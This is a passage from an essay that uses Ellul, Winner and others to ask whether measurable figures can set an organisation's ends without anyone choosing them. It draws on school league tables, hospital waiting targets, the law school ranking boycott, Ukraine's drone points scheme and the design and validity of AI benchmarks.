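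Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how much people gain by acting together. Suppose exercising together adds *c* to the value of each hour for each of the two friends, because they enjoy company. They get a total of 40 if they exercise apart and 30 + 10*c* if they walk or climb together, so exercising together is better if *c* is more than 1. Nguyen thinks the gain is large enough for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, but doubts that it is for fitness, music or family life. He proposes "value federalism", in which people would share some values on a large scale, share some within small communities and hold some alone, much as a federal country makes some laws nationally and others locally.

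The reply from cooperation defends shared measures well, but it is weaker as a defence of wanting them for their own sake. A nurse can report her clinic's vaccination rate to a ministry, and work hard to raise it, because she cares about the children. She can also object if the ministry starts counting expired doses, whereas someone who wanted only a higher rate would have no reason to object. Wanting the number does have the advantage of motivating people, which is why they buy Fitbits.

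It is hard to keep that advantage without letting the number replace the goal. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten that goal. In his book's subtitle, he promises to explain how to stop playing somebody else's game, but near the end he writes, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

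## Can measurability supply ends that nobody chose?

Ellul's critics say that nobody can pick the most efficient method without first choosing an end. The clinic that copied its rival because the monthly report included only patients seen suggests a way round this objection. In full, the argument has three premises:

1. People can rank methods by efficiency only once something has fixed the output.
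2. Where people have not settled on an end precisely enough to rank the options, they rank them by whatever measure is available.
3. Which measures are available depends mostly on existing technique.

If all three are true, people can select methods for their efficiency without anyone having chosen an end. The argument also assumes that people adopt the method that ranks highest. Ellul took this for granted, and it is often reasonable, since managers who rank their options and then pick the second will have to justify their choice.

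The words "precisely enough" matter in the second premise. A clinic's staff can agree that it exists to make people well and still not know whether to prefer many short consultations or fewer long ones. To choose, they would have to say which illnesses matter most, how well a patient has to be and how soon. Many organisations have stated purposes this vague, so the premise could apply to them even if nobody there is careless or cynical.

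### Waiting six months for an answer

For the same money, 20 patients a day recover at clinic A and 24 at clinic B. Suppose doctors cannot tell whether a patient has recovered until six months after the visit. In January, a new director has to choose one clinic's methods for both. Her only figures come from the appointment books, which show 40 patients a day at A and 30 at B, so she chooses A's methods. If someone had started following patients in January, she could have learned in July that B's methods were better, but nobody did. By July, both clinics use A's methods, and she has nothing to compare them with.

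The clinics keep appointment books because doctors and patients have to turn up at the same time. Nobody designed the books to settle what a clinic is for. Suppose the clinics had also owned a system that texts every patient after six months, perhaps to arrange repeat tests. Adding a question about recovery would have cost almost nothing, and the director would have seen that B did better. The staff could hold the same views about medicine in both cases, but the clinics would end up with different methods because they had bought different equipment, as the third premise would lead us to expect.

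But the six-month wait is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the director doesn't need to follow every patient. Telephoning about 270 patients from each clinic, roughly seven days' intake at A and nine at B, would give her a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference in daily recoveries with the usual statistical test. Choosing B's methods over A's would mean four more recoveries a day at each clinic, or 1,000 a year over 250 working days. A director who wanted people to recover would surely pay for 540 telephone calls. So cost alone doesn't explain why she would rank the clinics by the free measure. The second premise also depends on the pressures that make an existing number attractive, such as a funder who wants to compare clinics this month, or a director who expects to leave before any answer arrives.

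### The authors behind the premises

This argument is reconstructed from the work of different writers, none of whom states all of it. The first premise comes from Ellul's critics, whom the philosopher Wha-Chul Son reviews and answers in *Are We Still Pursuing Efficiency?* (Son, 2013). One of them, Stanley Carpenter, wrote that every calculation of efficiency involves "the drawing of boundaries", because whoever makes it has to focus on some properties and ignore others. An engineer might count the fuel a car burns and leave out its noise. Carpenter added that once everyone is used to a particular boundary, the limited measure becomes approved usage. People can therefore inherit a fixed output without having chosen it.

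The second premise is close to Yankelovich's second step, in which people disregard what is hard to measure. Ellul had noticed something similar in opinion research. The sociologist Ritzer (2013), in *Social Theory, McDonaldization and the Prosumer*, quotes Ellul's remark that "whatever cannot be expressed numerically is to be eliminated". Ellul said this happens either because nobody can count the thing or because it is too small to matter. The two reasons are easy to confuse, since something may look negligible only because nobody has counted it.

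The third premise applies Ellul's account of technical growth to measurement, which is itself a technique. In *The Technological System* (Ellul, 1977), he argued that techniques advance because earlier ones make new ones possible. An observation he cited about electricity planning shows how this can affect a measure. Planners base their forecasts on today's demand, which is partly a result of their own and their predecessors' decisions to build power stations. They may still read the figure as evidence only of what people want.

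Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, came closest to making the whole argument. He found reverse adaptation, or adjusting ends to fit the available means, in both individuals and large organisations. An individual may come to value speed or efficiency for its own sake. For example, people who learn speed reading may forget that reading slowly gives them time to think.

Winner describes several steps by which this happens across a society. As methods improve, people assume that they know their ends and stop discussing them. General ends then narrow to particular products, so someone who wants to get about comes to want a car, and with it a system of roads, fuel and repairs. People also want to know how well their methods are working, but they can ask this only in terms of what their techniques can measure. Winner's example is the entrance tests for American colleges. A four-hour, computer-marked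 test can cover only what a student can show by filling in squares with a pencil. It was not unusual for pupils in their final year to spend most of their time practising for the tests. Teachers warned the testing organisation that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests left it out.

This argument led Winner to Ellul's idea of automatism. Once people have adjusted their ends to what they can do and measure, he wrote, their selections proceed "almost as if by clockwork". This covers most of the second premise and the conclusion. But he did not offer it as an answer to the question "efficient at what?", and his examples usually begin with an end that people already have. For example, schools taught writing before the tests began to displace it. The second premise also covers organisations that never settled on an end and so had none for a measure to displace.

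### Choosing among several measures

Organisations usually have more than one measure. The American headquarters in Saigon, for example, had more than 180. Someone has to pick which one to use, and picking a measure looks a lot like choosing an end.

The clinics' appointment books, for instance, might also show how long patients wait. Suppose the average is 50 minutes at A and 15 at B, so B does better on this measure. Waiting time is as easy to record as the number of patients seen, so ease of measurement cannot settle which figure the director uses. If she goes by patients seen, she must have some other reason, and a critic can say that this reason reveals her end.

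Sometimes one option is better on every available measure. If A also had the shorter wait, the director could choose it without deciding how much either figure mattered. When each option is better on a different measure, she has to decide which measure matters more, but recovery is not among them. She may think carefully about whether patients mind waiting more than being turned away, and she may defend her decision well, but nobody has decided that recoveries should count for nothing.

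In such cases, the available measures limit the choice but don't determine it. This is a weaker claim than the second premise, but the limit could matter just as much to patients. If the director chose B for its shorter waits, more people would recover than at A, but only by luck.

Ellul's account of automatism overlooks the problem that options may be measured on more than one scale. In *The Technological System*, he wrote that one method imposes itself because its results "are counted, are measured, are obvious and indisputable", and he compared the decision with seeing that four is bigger than three. That comparison works only if everything is on one scale, but his next example has two. Huge numbers of trees were being cut down along French highways, although people increasingly needed trees for their health. Ellul wrote that the speed of cars prevailed over the trees without any deliberation.

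Speed is easy to measure, but road builders were unlikely to use any measure of the trees' contribution to health. The example therefore fits the second premise better than it fits Ellul's arithmetic. But Ellul gave no evidence of how the road builders decided. They may also have cut down trees to stop drivers from hitting them, an end that people could choose and defend.

### Measures that somebody wanted

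Many measures exist because somebody wanted them. For example, programmers set social media algorithms to select posts that maximise clicks or time on the site, which brings in advertising revenue. A firm that wants revenue has chosen an end and found a proxy for it, so measurability did not supply the end. *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul's sociology, uses these algorithms as an example of technique developing by itself, since they adjust to users' behaviour without further instructions. But it also notes that Ellul tends to downplay the role of firms and governments in innovation.

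Several of Winner's examples of reverse adaptation in organisations raise the same problem. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle, flights to the planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner wrote that its basic argument each time was that the country should not break up the team. Power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. In both cases, people fitted ends to the available means, but managers were also deliberately working for the survival or growth of their organisations. Winner obscures this in his headings by writing that "the system" seeks a mission or discovers a crisis, although he stipulated that his systems include people who think and act.

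Measures played little part in these two cases. Reverse adaptation is therefore broader than the pursuit of default ends, and examples of it do not automatically support the argument from measurability. The college tests do support that argument, because their form changed what people taught.

The best reply to the objection is that people may set up a measure for one purpose and later use it for another. Receptionists need the appointment book to arrange appointments, but a funder can use it to compare clinics. The people who introduced computer-marked tests need not have wanted anyone to write badly. In these cases, someone set up the measure for a purpose, but that purpose was not the end that later governed decisions.

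Ellul's discussion of reference databases shows how this can happen. Before a computer can store research on society, someone has to fix the meanings of words such as "class", "state" and "ideology", which different schools of thought define differently. Ellul recognised that whoever fixes a definition is also choosing a doctrine. A scholar who uses the database years later has to accept the definitions or do without the data, and may never learn that they were disputed. Dissenting scholars can still collect their own material, so Ellul's claim that unorthodox work would become impossible seems exaggerated, but he was right that a choice made by one person can become the default for others.

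People inside an organisation can find it hard to tell whether anyone chose the end it pursues. Suppose one funder asks clinics for the number of patients seen because she believes that many short consultations do the most good. Another asks for the same figure because every clinic can supply it. Only the first has chosen an end, but doctors under both funders receive the same form and feel the same pressure. To tell the cases apart, we would have to know why each funder asked.

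The same example shows why the argument needs its third premise. Without it, a critic could argue that measures exist only because people had already chosen the ends they serve, and so trace every default end back to someone's decision. The premise includes the word "mostly" because people can also commission new measures, as American officials did when they began grading hamlets in Vietnam. Existing technique limited how they could grade the hamlets, but it was not the reason they wanted to know how secure the hamlets were.

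### A clear winner that may not be efficient

Even if a measure determines which method prevails, that method may be efficient only at improving the measure. The director's ranking is clear and anyone can check it, but under it the clinics get a sixth fewer recoveries than they would with B's methods. Ellul claimed that the most efficient method prevails, but the argument from measurability shows only that the method with the best figures does.

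Son interprets Ellul in a way that allows for this. He argues that people in a technological society justify whatever they do "in the name of" efficiency, whether or not it is efficient. They can call either a nuclear power station or a regional solar power system efficient, depending on what they include in the calculation. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, one of the critics Son answers, holds that "efficiency does not explain success; success explains efficiency". In his view, people adopt a technology for various reasons and call it efficient afterwards. Son agrees that the description is unreliable, but says that having to justify every choice by efficiency already restricts people's freedom.

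This makes Ellul's thesis easier to defend but less like automatism. If people can make any option look efficient, they must be choosing a method on grounds other than the calculation. The director has less freedom if all she has is two figures, 40 and 30. But if she can choose between patients seen and waiting time, she can justify either clinic as the efficient one. The more freedom people have over what to count, the better Son's interpretation fits and the less the measure determines their choice.

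Ellul's account of nuclear reactors shows how easily a judgement of efficiency can depend on an unstated output. The United States built reactors that used enriched uranium. France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for bombs, and France also wanted independence from the United States. According to *The Technological System*, France spent enormous sums over fifteen years before its government gave up in 1969. Ellul concluded that only enriched uranium was usable, and that putting politics before technique normally leads to failure.

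Ellul called France's final decision on reactors technical because he took for granted that electricity was what mattered. A country that wanted plutonium and independence could reasonably have ranked the reactors differently. Even for electricity he overstated his case, since Canada built a successful nuclear industry on natural uranium. The French government had chosen an end, pursued it for years at great expense and then changed its mind.

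### Ellul's claim that technique has no ends

Ellul would probably have rejected this defence of his thesis. In *The Technological Society*, he wrote that technique "pursues no end, professed or unprofessed", and he devoted a long chapter of *The Technological System* to the idea. He reported that scientists, when asked what technical progress was for, said human happiness but could not say what kind. In his view, the only objective that really guided technicians was to do whatever had until recently been out of reach, and in their day-to-day work they used the instruments they had because they had them.

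In Ellul's account, researchers often find solutions before anyone has a problem. His example was makrolon, a plastic that is transparent, unbreakable and resistant to heat. He wrote that nobody had set out to make a material with these properties, but that people found it indispensable once it existed. In his view, they supplied a purpose afterwards because they did not like to think they had been following a process they did not direct.

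If Ellul was right, earlier techniques drive the development of new ones, so technique needs no end, chosen or default, and critics are wrong to look for one. Anyone who says that measurability supplies the missing end is therefore revising Ellul's theory. The revision seems necessary, because his thesis is about the most efficient method, and one method can be more efficient than another only relative to some end. The causes that led someone to invent a method do not show that it is more efficient.

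Ellul was not entirely consistent about this either. He quoted with approval the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's remark that consumption, production for profit and organisation are the true ends of modern society, while happiness and culture only seem to be. He also described "subgoal reduction", in which people replace an ideal with a series of smaller goals they know how to reach. He wrote that the ideal in the eighteenth century was happiness, and that during the nineteenth people came to accept well-being in its place, meaning the sum of many technical improvements.

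In Ellul's account, well-being is close to a default end. People moved towards it because existing techniques could provide it, without first comparing it with happiness and deciding that it was better. But being able to provide something is different from being able to measure it. A doctor may know how to comfort a frightened patient without having any way to record the result. Under Ellul's process, people would move towards comfort if it were easy to give, whereas if the argument from measurability is right, an organisation will neglect it unless someone can count it.

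Ellul might have been alarmed by what this revision implies, because he believed that people kept some independence as long as technique remained a collection of means. He thought the real danger was a goal that seemed "certain and obvious to everyone", which would make technique a closed system. A default end usually falls short of this. The clinics' staff may work to raise the number of patients seen while privately caring about something else. If they came to want the number for its own sake, as Nguyen describes, they would be closer to what Ellul feared.

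### Is choice impossible or only unusual?

The director can decide that recoveries matter more than the number of patients seen, pay for the telephone calls and adopt B's methods, even though the monthly figures will look worse. If she can do this, her preference for patients seen was a tendency, and "automatism" seems too strong a word.

The argument can support either a strong conclusion, that nobody can choose the end, or a weak one, that people usually don't. Both require the first premise, which concerns what efficiency means and does not depend on how people behave, but they require different versions of the other two premises.

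The strong conclusion holds only if an available measure always decides the ranking and people are unable to settle on an end, set the result aside, or devise a measure for an end they have chosen. None of this is plausible. The second premise applies only where people have not settled on an end, so it is consistent with people sometimes settling on one. Ellul acknowledged that the United States gave up its supersonic airliner. He considered such decisions very rare, but one is enough to show that choice is possible.

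Energy planners can start from a chosen end instead of extrapolating from today's demand. Son cites a method called "backcasting", which John Robinson proposed in 1982. Planners first decide how much energy people should be using at some future date, then work out the policies that would bring use to that level. They still need figures and calculations to do this.

The weak conclusion can hold despite exceptions like these. It requires that the second premise be true in most cases where people choose between methods, that the third be true of most of the measures they use, and that they usually adopt the method that ranks highest. Well-known failures cannot establish how often any of this happens, because writers discuss cases like the body count and the college tests for their bad results. A fair test would be to take a large sample of decisions, selected without regard to how they turned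 out, and count how often the people involved had already settled on an end.

The history of the bicycle shows why the sample would need to extend beyond large organisations. In a study that Son describes, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker found that early models with a huge front wheel lost out because people who wanted safety prevailed over those who wanted speed. This seems to go against the second premise, since speed is easier to measure than safety. But people buying a bicycle for themselves do not have to rank hundreds of machines on one scale or justify the result to a funder. A rider who has fallen off a tall bicycle can decide against it without measuring anything. The premise is more likely to hold where people choose on behalf of others and have to account for their decisions.

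Ellul moved between the strong and weak conclusions. In *The Technological System*, he took the strong one when he wrote that man is "absolutely not the agent of the choice". But when he defined automatism in the same chapter, he wrote that previous techniques induce choices which people can divert "only with great difficulty", and he accepted that several possibilities exist at the start. Winner was also closer to the weak conclusion. He thought that people remained in control in principle, but that reopening a decision would take "an extraordinary act of will" once they had adjusted their ends to their methods.

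The greater this difficulty is, the closer the weak conclusion comes to automatism. At the clinics, the director needs a few hundred telephone calls and has to wait six months. It may be harder to persuade the funder to accept fewer patients seen until she has something else to report.

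## When does a measure serve a chosen end, and can it be dropped?

The clinic director can defend her choice of recoveries to the funder only if somebody counts them. People who pursue an end across many schools or hospitals usually need figures, and they can't rely on each organisation to volunteer its own. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, examined whether secondary schools chose to report their latest exam results. In Cardiff, 12 of 17 schools did, and the five that didn't had significantly worse results than the local average. In Plymouth, only six of 16 did, and all six were above average. Parents who relied on voluntary reporting would have learned least about the schools with weaker results.

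This is the main argument for making everyone publish the same figure. Governments in the United Kingdom tested it by accident after 1999, when Scotland and Wales gained control of their schools and hospitals and made different decisions from England.

### Wales stops publishing its league tables

From 1992, the government published the exam results of every secondary school in England and Wales. Newspapers used them to rank schools in league tables by the share of pupils who got at least five GCSEs (the exams taken at 16) at grade C or above. In July 2001, the Welsh government stopped publishing the results in this form because, it said, neither teachers nor the public supported the tables. Wales continued to measure its schools, however. Pupils still sat the same exams, inspectors still visited, and local authorities still collected each school's results.

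Burgess and colleagues matched 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones and compared how their results changed. Both groups improved, but the Welsh schools did so more slowly. Their average share of pupils with five good GCSEs rose from 49.8 per cent before the decision to 54.6 per cent in 2004–2008, while the English schools' share rose from 46.4 to 54.7 per cent. After allowing for pupils' earlier test scores, poverty and school spending, the researchers estimated the loss at 3.4 percentage points on this measure and 1.92 grades per pupil across all subjects. The loss in grades is about 0.09 of a standard deviation among pupils, which they compare to the effect of adding eight pupils to a class of 30.

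The loss was uneven. In the quarter of schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier scores, the share of pupils with five good GCSEs was 7.3 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. There was no significant effect in the top quarter.

A school can raise its place in such a table by coaching pupils who are just short of a C and neglecting everyone else. Welsh schools fell behind English schools by almost the same amount, relative to the usual spread between schools, on both the ranked figure and pupils' average score over all subjects, which the newspapers did not use for ranking. If English schools had pulled ahead only through such coaching, the gap in average scores should have been much smaller. Burgess and colleagues also found no sign that Welsh schools became less segregated, by poverty or by ability, once the tables had gone, although critics had argued that league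 tables helped better-off families to gather in the best schools.

Their data could not show what else happened in the classroom, because both figures came from exams. An hour moved from music to exam practice would improve both. The researchers accept that schools may have broader aims, and that they can say nothing about these or teachers' morale. Welsh schools may have gained something that nobody recorded, although there is no evidence that they did.

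The timing is also a little odd, because the gap in grades was close to zero in 2004, reached 3.9 in 2006 and fell to 2.0 by 2008. England introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005 and Wales followed two years later, which may explain part of the peak. Burgess and colleagues think these qualifications carried too few points to explain the whole effect.

Still, exam results would have mattered without the league tables. Five good GCSEs were the minimum for further study, and employers valued them. For a pupil at a weak school, the published figure was a fair measure of something she needed.

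### Waiting for an operation in England

English hospitals had much stronger reasons to cheat than schools did. In 2000, the government set a maximum wait for non-emergency treatment, counted from when a specialist put the patient on the list. The limit was 18 months by March 2001 and fell in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Officials checked the figures monthly and published them. Managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs, while managers of successful hospitals gained more freedom in running them. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". Scotland had a 12-month limit for most of this time but did not publish each hospital's performance or punish managers for missing it.

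Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England and Scotland before and after the policy began. Beforehand, the average wait was about 26 days longer in England. The 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, was 105 days longer. The policy reduced the first gap by 13 days and the second by 55, about half of each.

These are differences between countries, and the researchers' estimates imply that more than half of the improvement came from waits getting longer in Scotland rather than shorter in England. They argue that English waits would also have lengthened without the targets, because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's. If something peculiar to those countries lengthened their waits, the true effect of the targets was smaller. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in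 England for Hospital Care* (2008), by the same team, found that the comparison depended on whether it used published or unpublished data, though the targets reduced long waits either way.

Hospitals did not achieve this by turning people away. Relative to Scotland, they admitted 11 per cent more non-emergency patients and put more people on the list. They treated as many emergency patients as before and kept patients in hospital for just as long. The death rate within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack started at roughly one in six and fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland. The targets probably didn't cause this fall, since death rates at English hospitals had no clear relation to how close a hospital was to missing its target. But there was no sign of the harm that many doctors had predicted.

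There was some manipulation. A hospital could suspend patients who were not ready for treatment, and the time they spent suspended did not count. It could also remove patients from the list, for example because they had gone elsewhere. For every extra percentage point of its patients who were about to pass the limit, a hospital made about 2 per cent more suspensions and 2.7 per cent more removals. Propper and colleagues suggest that this may just have been better management of the lists. They could not check, because their death rates covered only patients whom hospitals had treated, and some of those removed may never have been treated.

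The improvement may also have made short waits longer. According to the University of Bristol's *The success of ‘naming and shaming’*, a brief on later work, hospitals concentrated each year on the long waits that threatened their targets, to the detriment of people who had waited much less. In the comparison with Scotland, the added wait was small, about a day at the 10th and 25th percentiles.

Patients also wait before they join the official list. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and others of English hospital records from 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell drastically, but total waiting time in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before joining the list. Propper and colleagues studied earlier years, so this doesn't overturn their result. But a patient with a bad hip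 cares about the whole wait for her operation, including the time before she joins the list.

The government wanted shorter waits before it set a target for them. Reducing waiting lists was one of the Labour Party's five pledges in the 1997 election. Because people knew the target's purpose, they could recognise the later figures as a failure even though hospitals were meeting their targets. They could discover the failure only because the hospitals' records included dates that the target did not use.

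### Law schools try to leave a ranking

The Welsh government could stop publishing its tables because they were its own. American law schools could not stop the *US News* ranking, which had drawn many of them away from their separate missions in the years that Espeland and Sauder studied. The two sociologists found that some schools had moved applicants with weaker test scores into part-time programmes because the ranking did not then count those students.

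By 2022, the deans of the most successful law schools were complaining publicly. ABA Journal's *More top law schools boycott US News rankings* lists their objections. A fifth of a school's score depended on its students' test scores and grades, which encouraged schools to spend financial aid on high scorers instead of students in need. *US News* also did not count graduates as employed if their school was paying for them to do public-interest work, so schools that funded such work looked worse at finding people jobs.

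Yale and Harvard announced that November that they would stop sending data. By 19 January 2023, TaxProf Blog's *Updated U.S. News Law School Rankings Boycott Scorecard* (2023) listed 28 schools. The edition published that spring lacked data from 62 schools, about a third of the total, by a count of the table in TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025). They included New York University, which had at first decided to keep participating.

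*US News* ranked them anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* reports that it no longer needed the schools' cooperation because it changed its method to rely on figures they have to give the American Bar Association, their accreditor. It also met some of the complaints. 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott* reports that graduates who went on to further study would now get full weight in the employment figures, but that *US News* wanted more time to consider loan forgiveness and need-based aid. Need-based aid had been one of the schools' main reasons for leaving.

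The schools hadn't entirely left, either. Part of the score comes from a survey in which academics, lawyers and judges rate law schools. Above the Law's *Law School Rankings ‘Boycott’ Seems Like… Not So Much A Boycott* (2022) reported that Derek Muller, a law professor who votes in the survey, received promotional material from schools that had announced they were withdrawing. *US News* threw out the ratings that withdrawing schools gave to others. Excess of Democracy's *Did "boycotting" the USNWR law rankings affect those schools' peer scores* reported that the withdrawing schools' own ratings from other academics fell by an average of 0.043 on the five-point scale, compared with less than 0.01 for schools that stayed. This was a very small penalty for most of the schools that withdrew.

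Yet by the 2025 edition, 20 of the 62 schools had started sending data again, one was no longer ranked, and 41 were still withholding data. Of the 15 that had been ranked 16th or better at the start, 14 were still withholding data, compared with 27 of the other 47. An education lawyer had predicted something like this in Washington Square News' *As other top law schools boycott US News rankings, NYU stays put* (2022), saying that many lower-ranked schools could not risk leaving. Students and employers already know about Harvard, but a good school that few people have heard of may need the ranking to attract them. The ten schools in the bottom tier in 2025 were also withholding data, perhaps because they had little to lose.

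Withdrawing did little visible damage to the top schools. Penn, in its fourth year of withholding data, rose to fourth place in 2026, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026). Yale lost first place after 36 years, but to Stanford, which had also withdrawn. The ranking may have suffered more. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* cites a survey by the education company Kaplan in which 58 per cent of law school admissions officers said the rankings had lost some of their prestige in the last couple of years. Even so, in Bloomberg Government's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings*, the legal writer David Lat called a school's rank "definitely a factor" in its graduates' prospects.

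The withdrawals did make the ranking depend more on outcomes. LSAT Demon's *2026–2027 US News Law School Rankings Are Out* reports that employment and passing the bar exam made up 58 per cent of the score in the 2026 formula. That is probably closer to what many students want from a law school. But the ranking still applies one set of weights to every school, and a school that exists to train lawyers for poor clients has no more say in those weights than before.

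Leaving can do far more harm when the ranker has no other source of data. *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings* (Wooten, 2026) reports that several of the highest-ranked high schools in western New York fell thousands of places in a *US News* ranking in September 2026. The schools fell because New York State had not allowed the release of their results in Advanced Placement exams, which test college-level work.

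### Ukraine's price list for drone strikes

Ukraine's armed forces award drone units points for their strikes, under a scheme that began in 2024. Officials set the point values openly and change them when their priorities change. Units upload video of their strikes, which officials check before awarding points. The units can then exchange the points for drones and other equipment on Brave1, a state-run online market. The video requirement makes it harder to invent a kill than it was for American units reporting body counts in Vietnam.

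In the spring of 2025, a unit earned 40 points for destroying a tank and 6 for killing a Russian soldier. Officials had raised the reward for killing a soldier from 2 points as Russia relied more on small groups of infantry, and they doubled it to 12 that autumn. To earn as much as it would for one tank, a unit had to kill 20 soldiers at 2 points each, but only seven at 6 points. Commanders have always had to weigh such targets against each other, but they seldom publish how much they value each one.

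Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who launched the scheme, told Politico in 2025 that the number of Russian soldiers killed had doubled within a month of the increase from 2 points to 6. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Some of the rise may have come from units taking more care to film and submit strikes they would have made anyway. But if units did switch from targeting vehicles to targeting infantry, they did what the officials intended.

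Some soldiers were less impressed, telling the BBC in July 2025 that units tried to claim each other's hits and that some attacked already disabled vehicles to earn points. Video can confirm that a drone hit a vehicle, but not whether the hit was worth a drone. A unit whose presence deters an attack also gets no credit, because there is nothing to film.

The officials, at least, chose this end deliberately. They decided that infantry mattered more than before, could give their reasons, and changed the points to match. But they can award points only for what a camera can confirm, so what can be measured still limits their choice.

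### Who is able to overrule a measure

In each of these cases, people could find fault with a measure more easily if they had said beforehand what it was for. But to change the measure, they also needed the agreement of someone with authority over it. The law deans explained in detail how the ranking discouraged need-based aid, but *US News* still set the formula.

That person also needs information from a source other than the measure. Ukrainian officials can change the tariff at any time, but they can't work out from point totals whether a dead soldier should earn 6 or 12 without knowing what is happening at the front. The Welsh government had the authority to end its league tables and kept collecting exam results, so it could have seen its schools falling behind England's. It had no comparable record of the broader education that might have made up for the loss. A second source can be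 a person rather than another statistic, such as an inspector who sits in on lessons and may notice that a school has stopped teaching music.

Whether people can drop a measure also depends on what they would lose by dropping it, as the pattern of returns among the law schools suggests. But the people who decide to drop it may not be the ones who lose. Ministers in Cardiff lost little by giving up league tables, while the pupils who lost most were at schools where results were already poor. This complicates the view that dropping a measure restores people's freedom to choose their ends.

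Four cases cannot show that all of these conditions are necessary, but the Welsh decision to give up the tables is alone enough to refute strong automatism, which implies that nobody could have chosen to do so. The weak version is harder to dismiss, because the conditions often hold for the people who set a measure but not for the people judged by it. A ministry in Kyiv that decides its tariff is wrong can change it within days, while a drone unit that reaches the same conclusion can act on it only by accepting fewer drones.

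## Do benchmarks and checkable tasks decide what AI is built to do?

Companies that develop AI models compete for places in rankings that outsiders compile, much as law schools do. Most of these models are language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer jobs. Nobody has a formula for how good a model is in general, so researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If developers work on whatever the benchmarks happen to cover, they could be pursuing ends that nobody chose. But they may also pick benchmarks that cover what they already wanted to build.

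### How a score becomes a goal

People first used benchmarks to buy computers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how a company published reports in 1962 that compared machines on the same sample jobs, so buyers didn't have to weigh each vendor's features one by one. By 1976, the US government was using standard sets of test programs to help decide which computers to buy.

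In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a similar system with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Critics had accused the field of falling for glamorous theories and ignoring performance. Under the new system, everyone trained their programs on the same public data, and a referee scored the results on a common task. DARPA's officials could read the scores instead of trusting anybody's theory, much as Congress could read the Corps of Engineers' ratios. Researchers could also test their work every hour instead of twice a year. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods.

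DARPA had chosen its end here. It wanted programs that could transcribe speech, and the benchmark helped it find the best method. Ellul's automatism fits such a case fairly well, because once someone has fixed the task and the scoring rule, the method with the highest score wins and little is left to discuss.

The score became a goal in its own right as more people came to depend on it. Researchers could see from a public ranking which score they had to beat, and their colleagues came to expect them to beat it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this the field's "iron rule": the case for a new method depends largely on whether it outperforms the best existing one on a relevant benchmark. Investors pay attention to scores too. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes that chief executives now recite their company's score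 on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

Judging research by benchmarks favours ideas that score well straight away. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that a new method has to compete with older ones that researchers have spent years tuning for the same tests. In the late 1990s, a rival method called the support vector machine did better on benchmarks than neural networks, and researchers turned to it. The benchmarks were right that neural networks performed worse on the computers of the time, but researchers also took the results as a guide to which method was worth pursuing. Once there were enough data and fast enough chips to train large neural networks, another benchmark, ImageNet, revealed their strength in 2012, and they later became the basis of modern AI.

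Raji and colleagues object more to the ends of benchmarks than to their methods. ImageNet tests whether a program can name what is in a photograph, and its creators presented it as a milestone toward general visual intelligence. The creators of GLUE, another benchmark, made a similar claim about understanding language. Raji and colleagues compare such tests to a museum in a Sesame Street book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world but has rooms like the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall. They found that the tasks in "general" benchmarks often looked like "samples of convenience", assembled from whatever a team could easily get.

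Their clearest example is a public archive of data sets that opened in 1987. Over the years researchers came to concentrate on a few of the sets, including one on iris flowers. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff later complained that legions of researchers had chased the best iris or mushroom classifier without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. They worked on irises because the data were at hand, like the clinics' appointment books, not because anyone had decided that the world needed irises sorted better. A researcher could reply that she only wanted to compare learning methods and never cared about irises. She would then need some reason, other than the data being easy to get, to think that the best method for irises was also the best for problems that mattered.

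### Do the tests measure what they name?

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers claim it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often benchmarks for language models meet this standard. They narrowed 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, held between 2018 and 2024, to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and 29 experts reviewed those.

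About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". About 12 per cent took all their tasks from readily accessible data, and another 27 per cent took some of them from it. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete tasks from real life. About 81 per cent scored at least some answers by whether they exactly matched a key, and 41 per cent used no other scoring method. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used statistics to show how much of a difference between models might be due to chance.

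Existing exams are attractive because they come with questions and an answer key, and a program can compare an answer with the key for almost nothing, as the argument's third premise would lead us to expect. But a test built from an exam also keeps the exam's peculiarities. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it would not show whether the model can handle awkward numbers. The percentages in the review are approximate, because when two people assessed the same article, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

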